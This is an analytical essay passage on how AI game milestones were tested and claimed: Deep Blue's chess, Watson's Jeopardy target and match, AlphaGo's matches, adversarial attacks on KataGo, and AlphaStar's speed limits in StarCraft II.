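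Chess came with a written notation, a large literature, numerical ratings and regular tournaments, so researchers could show steady progress. Minimax suited this environment because it was easy to program and hard to break, and it improved with every faster computer. Claude Shannon, who described it in 1950, had preferred a more selective search that examined only promising moves, as people do. But after a minimax program won the main computer championships of the early 1970s, most programmers gave up on selective search. Ensmenger thinks the Fredkin Prize then accelerated the "narrow focus on building machines that could defeat people".

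In 1958, Simon and Newell wrote that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons, so that it would help to explain human thought. The prize condition did not include this requirement. After the 1997 match, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

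The Deep Blue team would have accepted some of this. Hsu said that he and his colleagues set out to see what speed could do and never thought they were building an intelligent machine. Speed alone was not enough, and they spent most of the time between the matches working on chess knowledge. That knowledge was of little use outside chess, which supports Ensmenger's point about narrowness. His evidence is strongest for computer chess, where tournament results pushed out a rival method. It is weaker for AI as a whole, because he also describes researchers working on language, expert systems and statistical reasoning in the same decades. It is also hard to know what the chess programmers would have discovered if nobody had offered them a prize for winning.

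## Deriving a target from human winners: Jeopardy

After Deep Blue, IBM wanted another contest that would bring similar publicity but also lead to something it could sell. Executives called this a "grand challenge" internally, according to the magazine article *What Is I.B.M.'s Watson?* (Thompson, 2010). In 2004 one of them suggested Jeopardy, an American television quiz on which Ken Jennings was in the middle of a 74-game winning streak. Most people at IBM who looked at the idea thought it was impossible. David Ferrucci, who led IBM's question-answering research, accepted the challenge after a feasibility study in late 2006 and committed to finishing in three to five years.

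In Jeopardy, three players compete over boards of 30 clues, many of which depend on puns or hints. After the host reads a clue aloud, the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, and a wrong answer subtracts it. On a few clues, called Daily Doubles and Final Jeopardy, players bet part of their score instead. A good player therefore has to judge within seconds whether an answer is likely to be right.

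### The winners cloud

The engineers could not measure week-to-week progress toward "win a quiz show", so they looked for a measurable target in the records of past games. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) uses the share of clues a player attempts and precision, the share of those attempts that are right. The team plotted the winner of each of nearly 2,000 games as a dot, with the share attempted on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, and called the resulting cluster the "Winners Cloud". Winners at its center attempted 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those attempts right. Jennings averaged 62% of clues attempted and 92% precision.

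A computer appears on this chart as a curve because its engineers can choose how confident it must be before it answers. Suppose a system gets 40% of clues right when it answers every one. If its confidence estimates were perfect, it could answer only the half it was most confident about and get 80% of those right. If the estimates were meaningless, it would get 40% of the clues it attempted right, however few it attempted.

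IBM concluded that a champion-level system should answer roughly 70% of the clues with more than 80% precision, in three seconds or less. This target is not directly comparable with the winners' 40% to 50%, which includes only the clues on which they beat the others to the buzzer, whereas the computer's figure includes every clue it would have tried. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged this difference.

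*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014), a later IBM paper, estimated that the 100 most successful players in an archive of past games tried to buzz on about 80% of clues and were right on 89% of those they answered. IBM's target was lower on both counts, so a system could reach the cloud on the chart and still know less than the people in it.

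### What the target was worth

Imagine a game with N clues, each worth v dollars, in which a player wins every buzz it attempts. It attempts a share c of the clues and answers with precision p. It gains v on each of N·c·p right answers and loses v on each of N·c·(1 − p) wrong ones, so its expected score is:

N·v·c·p − N·v·c·(1 − p) = N·v·c·(2p − 1)

A player at IBM's target, with c = 0.70 and p = 0.80, earns 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of the total value on the board. A player near the middle of the winners cloud, with c = 0.45 and p = 0.90, earns 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. On a board of 30 clues worth $1,000 each, the first player would earn $12,600 and the second $10,800. The first player is less accurate but earns more because it attempts many more clues.

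This assumes that the computer wins every buzz. The human's 45% already excludes the clues lost to faster opponents, so a system at the target level would have to win about six of every seven buzzes it attempted to match that score. IBM's plan therefore required both fast buzzing and correct answers.

### From the baseline to 2010

The team first spent four weeks adapting IBM's existing question-answering system, PIQUANT, and testing it on 500 randomly chosen clues. PIQUANT got 47% right on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, and 13% right overall. By the formula above, any precision below 50% loses money, so PIQUANT would have scored better by not answering at all.

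The replacement, Watson, ran on a new design called DeepQA. Given the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", it analyzed the wording in several ways, searched a large store of text, and collected several hundred possible answers. A quick filter cut these to about 100. Watson then searched again for evidence about each candidate and found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs scored this evidence. A program that only matched words could not separate Ford from Nixon, since the sentence contains both names, but one that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon. A model trained on old clues with known answers then combined the scores into a ranking and a confidence estimate.

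By the end of 2008 Watson reached about 70% precision at 70% attempted, on 12,000 clues the team had kept out of development. But a single processor took two hours to answer one clue. The team spread the work over thousands of processor cores, and by 2010 Watson reached about 85% precision at 70% attempted, which passed the accuracy target. Whether it met the speed target is less clear, because Ferrucci and colleagues reported only that more than 85% of clues took five seconds or less.

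The team also used the chart to guide its daily work. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci 2010), a slide presentation with the same title as the paper, shows dated curves rising from the December 2006 baseline to a November 2010 version. The team tested the whole system every two weeks and added a new component only if it improved the overall result. When the curve reached the lower edge of the cloud in 2008, IBM executives called Harry Friedman, the show's executive producer, to propose a match.

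Ferrucci (2013) explained that the team picked test clues at random to avoid unconsciously choosing ones Watson could handle. But when a researcher sorted the clues by date, the team discovered that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show had made its clues quirkier. Its average score across many years of clues therefore overstated how ready it was for the current show, and the team had to keep working on the newer style.

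### The terms of the contest

IBM and the producers agreed to leave out two kinds of clue. One kind depends on pictures, sound or video, such as a photograph of a B-52 bomber that contestants must identify. The other needs special instructions from the host. In one such category, players had to split a word into two postal abbreviations, so that "Vain" gave Virginia and Indiana.

Gondek (2010), in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!*, defended omitting audiovisual clues by pointing out that the show also omits them for contestants with impaired sight or hearing. This precedent is fair but does not cover the special instructions, which the producers could have sent to Watson as text. IBM disclosed both exclusions in its technical paper before the match. It also kept other wordplay, such as categories that require rhyming answers.

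Watson received each clue electronically as it appeared on the board, and it had no internet access. IBM and Sony, which owned the show, argued for months over the details, according to McKinsey's *Changing the game*, a former contestant's account of playing Watson. One dispute was whether the computer needed a mechanical hand to press the buzzer. The producers wanted one, and IBM agreed to mount a mechanical thumb on a standard buzzer.

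The choice of clues mattered too, because writers who knew about the match could have targeted the machine's weaknesses. For the televised games, a third party drew the clues at random from games that had never aired. For practice games at IBM's laboratory, the producers supplied clues from episodes they had taped but not yet broadcast. Neither the engineers nor the human players could have seen them.

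These practice games are the best evidence of Watson's strength. Between October 2009 and March 2010, it won 47 of 73 games (64%) against ordinary former contestants. After improvements, it won 39 of 55 (71%) against people who had reached at least the semifinals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions. Three equally good players would each win about a third of their games, so luck cannot explain this record.

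SmartData Collective reported that IBM had pushed for the games against strong players partly to have a scientific record in case Watson lost on television. A system that wins 71% of its games still loses more than one in four, and Ferrucci said in the AI Podcast's *David Ferrucci* interview that a huge technical success could still lose "that one game". For Deep Blue, the public had little more than the match itself to judge by.

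IBM made its practice opponents sign agreements not to discuss Watson's strengths and weaknesses, so the televised opponents had little to study. The Watson team, by contrast, had used records of about 3,000 past episodes to model how people bet, buzz and choose clues. Kasparov had complained of a similar imbalance in 1997.

### The 2011 match and "Toronto"

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's biggest money winner, in January 2011 at IBM's laboratory, before an audience of its executives and clients. The show broadcast the two games over three days in February. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

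The margin makes the match look more one-sided than it was. IBM researchers acknowledged to Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, that if Jennings had won a late Daily Double, the last clue might have decided the result. The score also combines knowledge with betting. Tesauro and colleagues had trained Watson's betting over millions of simulated games and given it a method for finding Daily Doubles, neither of which has much to do with understanding language.

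Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and second largest for a World War II battle. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago. Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*, reported Ferrucci's explanation that Watson had learned to treat the category as weak evidence, because answers on the show often do not fit it literally. The engineers had tried strict rules, but these caused other mistakes. For example, a rule that the answer to a "month" clue must be one of the 12 calendar months excluded Ramadan.

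Watson had only 14% confidence in Toronto and 11% in Chicago. It would not have answered an ordinary clue with so little confidence, but everyone must answer in Final Jeopardy. It had bet only $947, so it lost little. In one sense this was a success, because Watson correctly assigned low confidence to a poor answer. The error also showed that a system can reach the chart's target while giving absurd answers to the hardest 30% of clues, because precision at 70% attempted leaves them out.

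### The buzzer

IBM's researchers conceded that Watson had benefited from the "buzzer factor". When its confidence in an answer was high, Watson could buzz within about 10 milliseconds of the signal that opened the buzzers. It buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues in one round.

IBM replied that people have an advantage of their own, an argument Gondek had published before the match. The best contestants listen to the host and time their press for the instant the signal comes on, while Watson could only react to the signal. People can therefore beat even Watson's fastest reaction, although they must wait a fraction of a second if they press too soon. Thompson watched more than 20 practice games and often saw people beat Watson to the buzzer, especially on short clues that left it too little time to compute. Rutter and Jennings both told Markoff that Watson's speed was not necessarily unfair.

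IBM's figures suggest that human players' anticipation did not cancel out Watson's advantage on the buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson would win about 80% of contested buzzes against two average players, 73% against champions and 70% against the best players. If all three players were equally fast, each would win a third. Watson still had to answer correctly, so speed alone could not have won the match. But Jennings and Rutter may have known many of the answers that Watson gave first. A written test on the same clues would have separated knowledge from reaction time. Reaction time later became a point of dispute in video games as well.

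### From quiz clues to patients

Ferrucci and colleagues wrote before the match that winning would not "close the book" on question answering. IBM's executives were more ambitious. John Kelly, head of research, told Thompson he wanted to create "a Watson M.D." IBM planned to announce the day after the final broadcast that it would work with Columbia University and the University of Maryland on an assistant for physicians. Executives said the assistant might be available in as little as 18 months.

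IBM had some evidence that DeepQA could move to new subjects. In 2008 the team tried it on questions from a government-run competition. It got about 35% right at first and more than 60% after the team added suitable components and retrained it. But like Jeopardy clues, these questions had short factual answers. So did the 188 questions in IBM's early medical test, which came from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz run by the American College of Physicians. One answer was the name of the rash associated with Lyme disease. Ferrucci's slides presented this test as only a beginning and listed harder steps to come, such as reasoning from a patient's entire medical record.

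Those steps proved much harder than the quiz. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors and never put it into clinical use. University of Texas auditors criticized how the hospital handled the contracts but did not assess the technology, so the failure may have been due as much to management as to Watson. The evidence against another product, Watson for Oncology, is more direct. In 2018, the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents in which the company's medical specialists and customers had identified unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations.

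The training data help explain the difference. For Jeopardy, IBM had many thousands of real clues, each with an accepted answer. Watson for Oncology was trained on recommendations that doctors at one New York hospital had supplied for a small number of hypothetical patients. Cancer treatment has no such set of accepted answers, and experts at different hospitals can reasonably disagree.

Some medical results were better. The game-show historian Nedeff describes a test at the University of North Carolina in which Watson agreed with doctors' treatment choices in 99% of about 1,000 cases and found additional options for 30% of the patients. A doctor there credited Watson's ability to read new papers and lists of clinical trials, which is close to what it did on television. But neither result shows that patients fared better.

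IBM formed its Watson Health unit in 2015 and spent billions of dollars on acquisitions for it. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell the unit's data and analytics business to an investment firm. The company's own history, *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, lists later uses of Watson in finance, weather forecasting and water conservation but does not mention medicine.

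## Raising the opponent, then retiring the system: Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why Go seemed the hardest of the classic games for AI. The number of possible continuations is enormous, and it is difficult to judge who is ahead in a given position. A search like Deep Blue's depends on such judgments.

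DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, built its program AlphaGo around two neural networks. The policy network suggested promising moves, and the value network estimated who would win. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. AlphaGo used both networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looked ahead mainly along the most promising sequences of moves. Between October 2015 and May 2017, DeepMind tested AlphaGo on increasingly strong human players and made new claims as it went.

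### Fan Hui, October 2015

DeepMind held the first match in private against Fan Hui, a professional who had just won his third European championship in a row. Toby Manning of the British Go Association refereed. He had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would tell him what the event was.

Manning's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* describes two sets of five games. In the morning games, each player had an hour followed by three 30-second countdown periods, while the afternoon games used only the countdown. AlphaGo won all five morning games. It won the afternoon set only 3–2, according to notes on the University of Alberta's website.

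DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, when its paper appeared in *Nature*. Silver and colleagues claimed the first defeat of a human professional on a full-sized board, "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". The claim is true whichever games one counts, but the gap in strength looks wider at 5–0 than at 8–2. A player equal to Fan would win all five games about 3% of the time, and at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time. Manning thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but could not tell by how much, and he doubted it could beat the world's best. Fan thought he would have done better with more time.

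Because the match was private, DeepMind could also have hidden a defeat and tried again with a better program.

### Lee Sedol, March 2016

DeepMind gave up that option for the next match. Hassabis (2016) published the terms in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* before the first game in Seoul. The opponent was Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. The games had no handicap, each side had two hours plus three 60-second countdown periods, and the winner of the match would receive $1 million.

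AlphaGo won 4–1. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called the win a major milestone that had come a decade earlier than many predicted. He described Lee as the best player of the past decade, which does not necessarily mean the best player at the time.

The two sides had also agreed to play all five games whatever the score. AlphaGo secured the match by winning the first three. In the fourth, it was in a strong position until Lee found a brilliant 78th move. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and lost. If the match had ended after the third game, the public would have seen a 3–0 victory and no sign of this weakness.

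As with Deep Blue, the match was too short to measure strength well. Games under these rules cannot end in a draw, and an evenly matched player would win at least four of five games 19% of the time (6 in 32).

Lee also faced a stronger program than the one in the *Nature* paper, so the Fan Hui games were a poor guide to what he would meet. DeepMind had enlarged the networks and trained them for longer. On its later rating scale, the version that played Fan Hui scored 3,144 and the version that played Lee scored 3,739, a gap that implies the newer version would win about 97% of games between them.

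### Sixty anonymous games

Around New Year 2017, an improved version, later known as AlphaGo Master, played professionals anonymously on two Asian Go servers. It won 60 games and lost none. A match list hosted by CWI, a Dutch research institute, lists these as fast games against various opponents.

This unofficial series is much stronger statistical evidence than the match in Seoul. An equal player would win 60 games in a row less than once in 10¹⁸ attempts. DeepMind could have manufactured the score only by leaving out losses, not by choosing when to stop, since 60–0 requires 60 consecutive wins under any stopping rule.

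The conditions were less demanding, though. Fast games give people little time to think, and opponents who did not know they were playing AlphaGo had no reason to probe for a machine's weaknesses. The series shows that AlphaGo was far stronger than top professionals in quick games, but it is weaker evidence about long games against a prepared opponent.

### Ke Jie and retirement

In May 2017 the same version played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. Google DeepMind had said the three games would push AlphaGo to its limits, or perhaps beyond them. AlphaGo won all three, the first by half a point. It tried to maximize its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so the half-point win does not mean the game was close.

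The table compares the four tests. The last column gives the lowest win rate that is reasonably consistent with each result. A player with that win rate would do at least as well one time in twenty. The calculation assumes that the chance of winning is the same in every game.

| Opponent | AlphaGo's score | Chance for an equal player | Win rates below this are implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, slower games | 5–0 | 3% | 55% |
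| Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 19% | 34% |
| Online professionals | 60–0 | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ | 95% |
| Ke Jie | 3–0 | 12.5% | 37% |

Three games against Ke Jie therefore added little statistical evidence. But they filled a gap left by the online games, because Ke was then ranked number one and knew he was playing AlphaGo.

*AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017), published on the day of the last game, called the event "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program" and announced that AlphaGo would play no more matches. The team would move on to "the next set of grand challenges", such as finding new medicines and materials. DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself and promised a final paper, which it hoped other developers would use to build strong programs.

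DeepMind had a better case for stopping than IBM did in 1997. It had already played a long series, and it published enough for others to rebuild the method. But it did not release the program, so outsiders could not look for opponents that might beat it.

### From beating people to beating programs

Later in 2017 DeepMind changed what counted as success. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It learned without human games by playing itself, starting with random moves. At each turn a search looked ahead and usually found a better move than the network alone would have picked. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next round of searching stronger.

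After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played the version that had beaten Lee, under the time limits used in Seoul, and won 100–0. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Under the new criterion, the program had to beat its predecessors and do so without learning from people. DeepMind tested the second requirement by training a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better but lost to the self-taught one.

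Programs are convenient opponents because they can play a hundred long games under identical conditions, which no champion would agree to. But DeepMind now owned both players, so the results compared its programs only with each other. Silver and colleagues included the Fan and Lee matches in their rating calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". The argument that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman was that it had beaten a program that had beaten Lee, so it should beat Lee too.

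The paper also suggests that a self-taught program can learn things in a strange order. AlphaGo Zero learned only late in its training to handle "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) added generality to the criterion. It describes AlphaZero, for which DeepMind applied one learning method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the champion shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, eight losses and two draws.

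AlphaZero won 60–40 in Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The paper acknowledges that DeepMind did not repeat the much longer training used for its strongest Go programs. The result was therefore good evidence that the method was general, but not that AlphaZero was the new best Go player.

### Average case and worst case

All of these tests measured how AlphaGo did against opponents who were trying to play good Go. An opponent may instead look for one mistake that the program makes reliably.

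Let w(o) be a program's chance of beating opponent o, and q(o) the share of its games it plays against o. Its average-case performance is the sum of q(o) × w(o) over all opponents. Its worst-case performance is the lowest w(o) over all possible opponents. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against one specialist, whom it meets once in a thousand games. Its average is 98.9%, but its worst case is at most 3%.

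In game theory, exploitability is how far a player's worst-case result falls below what perfect play would guarantee. Nobody can calculate it exactly for Go, because that would mean working through the whole game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead estimated it by training a second program to beat a fixed one. They argue that the difficulty of finding an exploit matters too. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same worst case as a program that always resigns, but it is the better player.

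Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tried this on an AlphaZero-style Go program they had trained themselves. Their attacker learned to win consistently by exploiting the scoring rules. It steered the game to a final position in which people would have removed the attacker's dead stones and awarded the win to the program, but the computer rules counted those stones. Although this was a real error under the rules the program was using, a skeptic could dismiss it as a technicality.

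### Attacking KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence harder to dismiss. The team attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by an AlphaZero-style method.

Their attacker began with random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to a stronger one each time it won often enough. It learned only from its own side's moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it was learning to beat this particular opponent. It could query the network but not see its weights.

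The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which also exploited the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this exploit and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

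The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who in turn lose to KataGo. This cycle undermines DeepMind's reasoning for AlphaGo Zero, that a program that beats one player would also beat everyone that player can beat. That inference is usually sound for ordinary players, but it fails for an opponent trained to exploit one program.

People could also copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players used cyclic attacks against several more leading programs.

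### Defenses

KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win, losing all 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even when it searched about 4,000 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) sets criteria for a successful defense. The program should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, and training a reliable attacker should take a lot of compute. None of the three approaches tested met these criteria.

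- **Training on known attacks.** A new cyclic attacker won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even with 65,536 positions searched per move. Against the December 2023 network, another attacker found a different weakness, which made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the attackers it had trained against. The next one won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096.
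- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighboring points on the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program using a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It lost 78% of games to an adapted cyclic attacker.

These defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. *ResTNet* (2024) also reports that attacks succeeded far less often against a network that mixes the two designs. But that test used the existing cyclic attack, and stopping a known attack had already proved much easier than stopping a new one.

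### What this implies about AlphaGo

Nobody outside DeepMind could run these attacks on AlphaGo, so its weaknesses can only be inferred. AlphaGo Zero probably misjudged cyclic groups too. It used the same kind of network and self-play training as KataGo, and the weakness appeared in several programs that different teams had trained separately. The evidence is weaker for the versions that played Lee and Ke, which had also learned from human games and used hand-designed features. Nobody knows whether those differences would have protected them.

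The KataGo results do not establish how often an attack on AlphaGo would win, or that Lee or Ke could have found one. Wang's attacker needed a copy of its opponent to practice on, and Lee had only five games against AlphaGo. The results also do not cast doubt on DeepMind's match claims, since AlphaGo did beat the people it played. But all 75 of its wins over people in these tests came against opponents who never had a copy of it to practice on.

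## Limiting the player or the game: StarCraft II and Dota 2

DeepMind and OpenAI turned to competitive video games after AlphaGo. These games run continuously, hide much of the map from each player, and reward speed as well as planning. Canaan and colleagues contrast them with AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, where a person placed the program's stones and using a robot arm would not have made the match much fairer. A program that connects directly to a video game never has to find a unit on a screen or aim a mouse, so its developer must decide how fast it may act and how much it may see. The developer can also simplify the game. DeepMind eventually placed its limits mainly on the player, and OpenAI mainly on the game.

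### StarCraft II and the limits of human players

StarCraft II tournament games are usually between two players, who each choose one of three races with different units and buildings. They gather resources, build bases and armies, send units to scout, and try to destroy each other's buildings. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single strategy beats all the others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced its StarCraft program, said the game had emerged "by consensus" as a grand challenge for AI.

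Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), where an action is a command to the game. Professionals average several hundred. The camera view is the part of the map that the screen shows in detail. A person has to move it to look elsewhere, so they cannot watch two distant battles at once. Reaction delay is the time between an event and the player's response.

AlphaStar received a list of units with their positions and health directly from the game, instead of looking at a screen, and sent back commands. DeepMind first trained it to imitate recorded human games, then created a "league" of many versions that learned by playing each other. Some were trained for specific purposes, such as beating one particular rival, which kept the league from settling on a single style.

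### The first demonstration

In December 2018, AlphaStar won private matches against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by 5–0. DeepMind announced the results the following month and wrote that the matches had taken place "under professional match conditions" and "without any game restrictions".

This was accurate in a narrow sense, because DeepMind had not removed any units or rules from the game. But the test covered only a small part of StarCraft II. Both sides always played the Protoss race, which is only one of the six possible pairings of races, and every game used the same map. TLO specializes in a different race, although DeepMind considered him a Grandmaster, the highest rank, with Protoss too. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players, so his defeats are better evidence than TLO's.

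AlphaStar also played without a camera, so it could see every visible unit on the map at once. Enemy units outside its own units' sight stayed hidden, as they do for people. The professionals faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so a weakness they noticed in one game might be missing from the next.

On the day of the announcement, MaNa played one more game, live, against a new version that had to move a camera. He found that it could not manage its army sensibly when he harassed it, and he won. DeepMind had trained this version for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat him. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) suspected that the short training and the camera caused the loss, but could not rule out that the earlier versions had similar flaws and that MaNa had needed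 a few games to find one.

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions, "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". To rule out the interface, it cited the camera version's almost identical rating in its internal league. However, this rating came from games between versions of AlphaStar, and the camera version had lost its only reported game against a person. In a later DeepMind experiment, using the camera reduced an early version's win rate against the game's built-in "elite" opponent from 96% to 87%. That version had been trained only on human games.

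### Average speed and bursts of speed

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM) in these matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. By this measure, AlphaStar seems to have been slower than both men.

But an average can hide short bursts. Suppose one player gives 280 commands a minute throughout a ten-minute game, while another gives 260 except during 30 seconds of fighting, when the rate rises to 660. Both average 280 APM, but the second player has much finer control of the battle that may decide the game.

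Korzekwa looked for such bursts in the recordings. In the second game against MaNa, the highest rate over any five seconds was 615 APM for MaNa and 495 for AlphaStar. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably won it the game, where it moved units individually, picked off vulnerable enemies and used special abilities to disable others.

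Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher in each of its wins over MaNa. He concluded that its speed had probably influenced the results substantially. His analysis does not prove that AlphaStar would have lost at human speed. Korzekwa was not an expert player, and he had to judge by eye which commands belonged to combat and which were wasted. He had expected the comparison to be easy but found it hard, even with a record of every command.

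Five days after its announcement, DeepMind added a clarification that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

### The October 2019 criterion

In October DeepMind published a second announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), which called the January program "preliminary". The new version played as and against all three races, used a camera, and had a tighter limit on its actions. Success meant reaching Grandmaster, the rank reserved for a region's top 200 players, on the official European server. DeepMind again used the phrase "without any game restrictions", but for a much broader test.

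The new limit was 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. DeepMind counted selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target as one action, but the game may count them as three, so the limit allowed up to 792 actions a minute on the game's own counter. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) provides a better comparison because it gives the whole distribution of speeds, counting only effective actions. With Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 a minute and people averaged 165. In the fastest 0.1% of moments, AlphaStar exceeded 503 and people exceeded 739. AlphaStar's bursts were now slower than human ones, which answered the main complaint about the January matches.

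AlphaStar also took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw, and it decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later. It could therefore react late to an unexpected attack.

DeepMind tested how much speed mattered by training versions of AlphaStar with different speed limits, using one map and one pairing of races. Halving the limit barely changed AlphaStar's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that versions without a limit spent their training on fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies. The results support DeepMind's view that AlphaStar did not need superhuman speed, but the experiment compared programs only with other programs.

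DeepMind set the limits in consultation with professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's publisher. In the paper, TLO says that AlphaStar's control "doesn't feel superhuman" and that playing against it feels very fair. TLO knew the game far better than DeepMind's researchers, but he was a member of the team and an author of the paper, so his approval was not an independent check.

The test had stronger safeguards than the private matches in December. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part, and Blizzard's matchmaking system chose the opponents and maps. DeepMind stopped an earlier round while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar. In the final round, AlphaStar won 25 of 30 games with Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other two races, Terran and Zerg.

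### What "above 99.8%" means

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 players active enough to have a rank on the European server. The remaining 0.2% is about 180 people, including the best professionals in the region. The percentage doesn't show how AlphaStar compared with those professionals.

The ratings are more informative. TLO had a rating of 6,336, while AlphaStar's were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Blizzard's model converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

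chance that A beats B ≈ Φ((A's rating − B's rating) / 568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% for equal ratings and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. By this formula, TLO would beat the Protoss version 54% of the time, the Terran version 69% and the Zerg version 81%. Each of AlphaStar's ratings is based on thirty games and is uncertain by roughly 250 to 300 points in either direction. That is too much uncertainty to tell whether TLO or the Protoss version was stronger, but the Zerg version was probably weaker than TLO.

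DeepMind tested AlphaStar under stricter conditions in October, but against weaker opponents. In December, a version that acted faster and could view more of the map at once had beaten MaNa, one of the world's best Protoss players. The following October, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster under limits much closer to human ones, but DeepMind reported no new match against MaNa or a player of his strength.

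AlphaStar played its ladder games anonymously, which kept them fair but prevented opponents from studying it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play", the kind of weakness that researchers later found in Go programs. Korzekwa watched recordings from players who believed they had met AlphaStar, and saw it trap itself inside its own base with buildings and persist with failing tactics. MaNa praised the new version but said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

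### Dota 2, one player at a time

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a "hero", a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. In the version OpenAI worked with, the teams chose their heroes from a pool of 117 before each game. Some combinations work much better than others, so choosing well is part of the skill.

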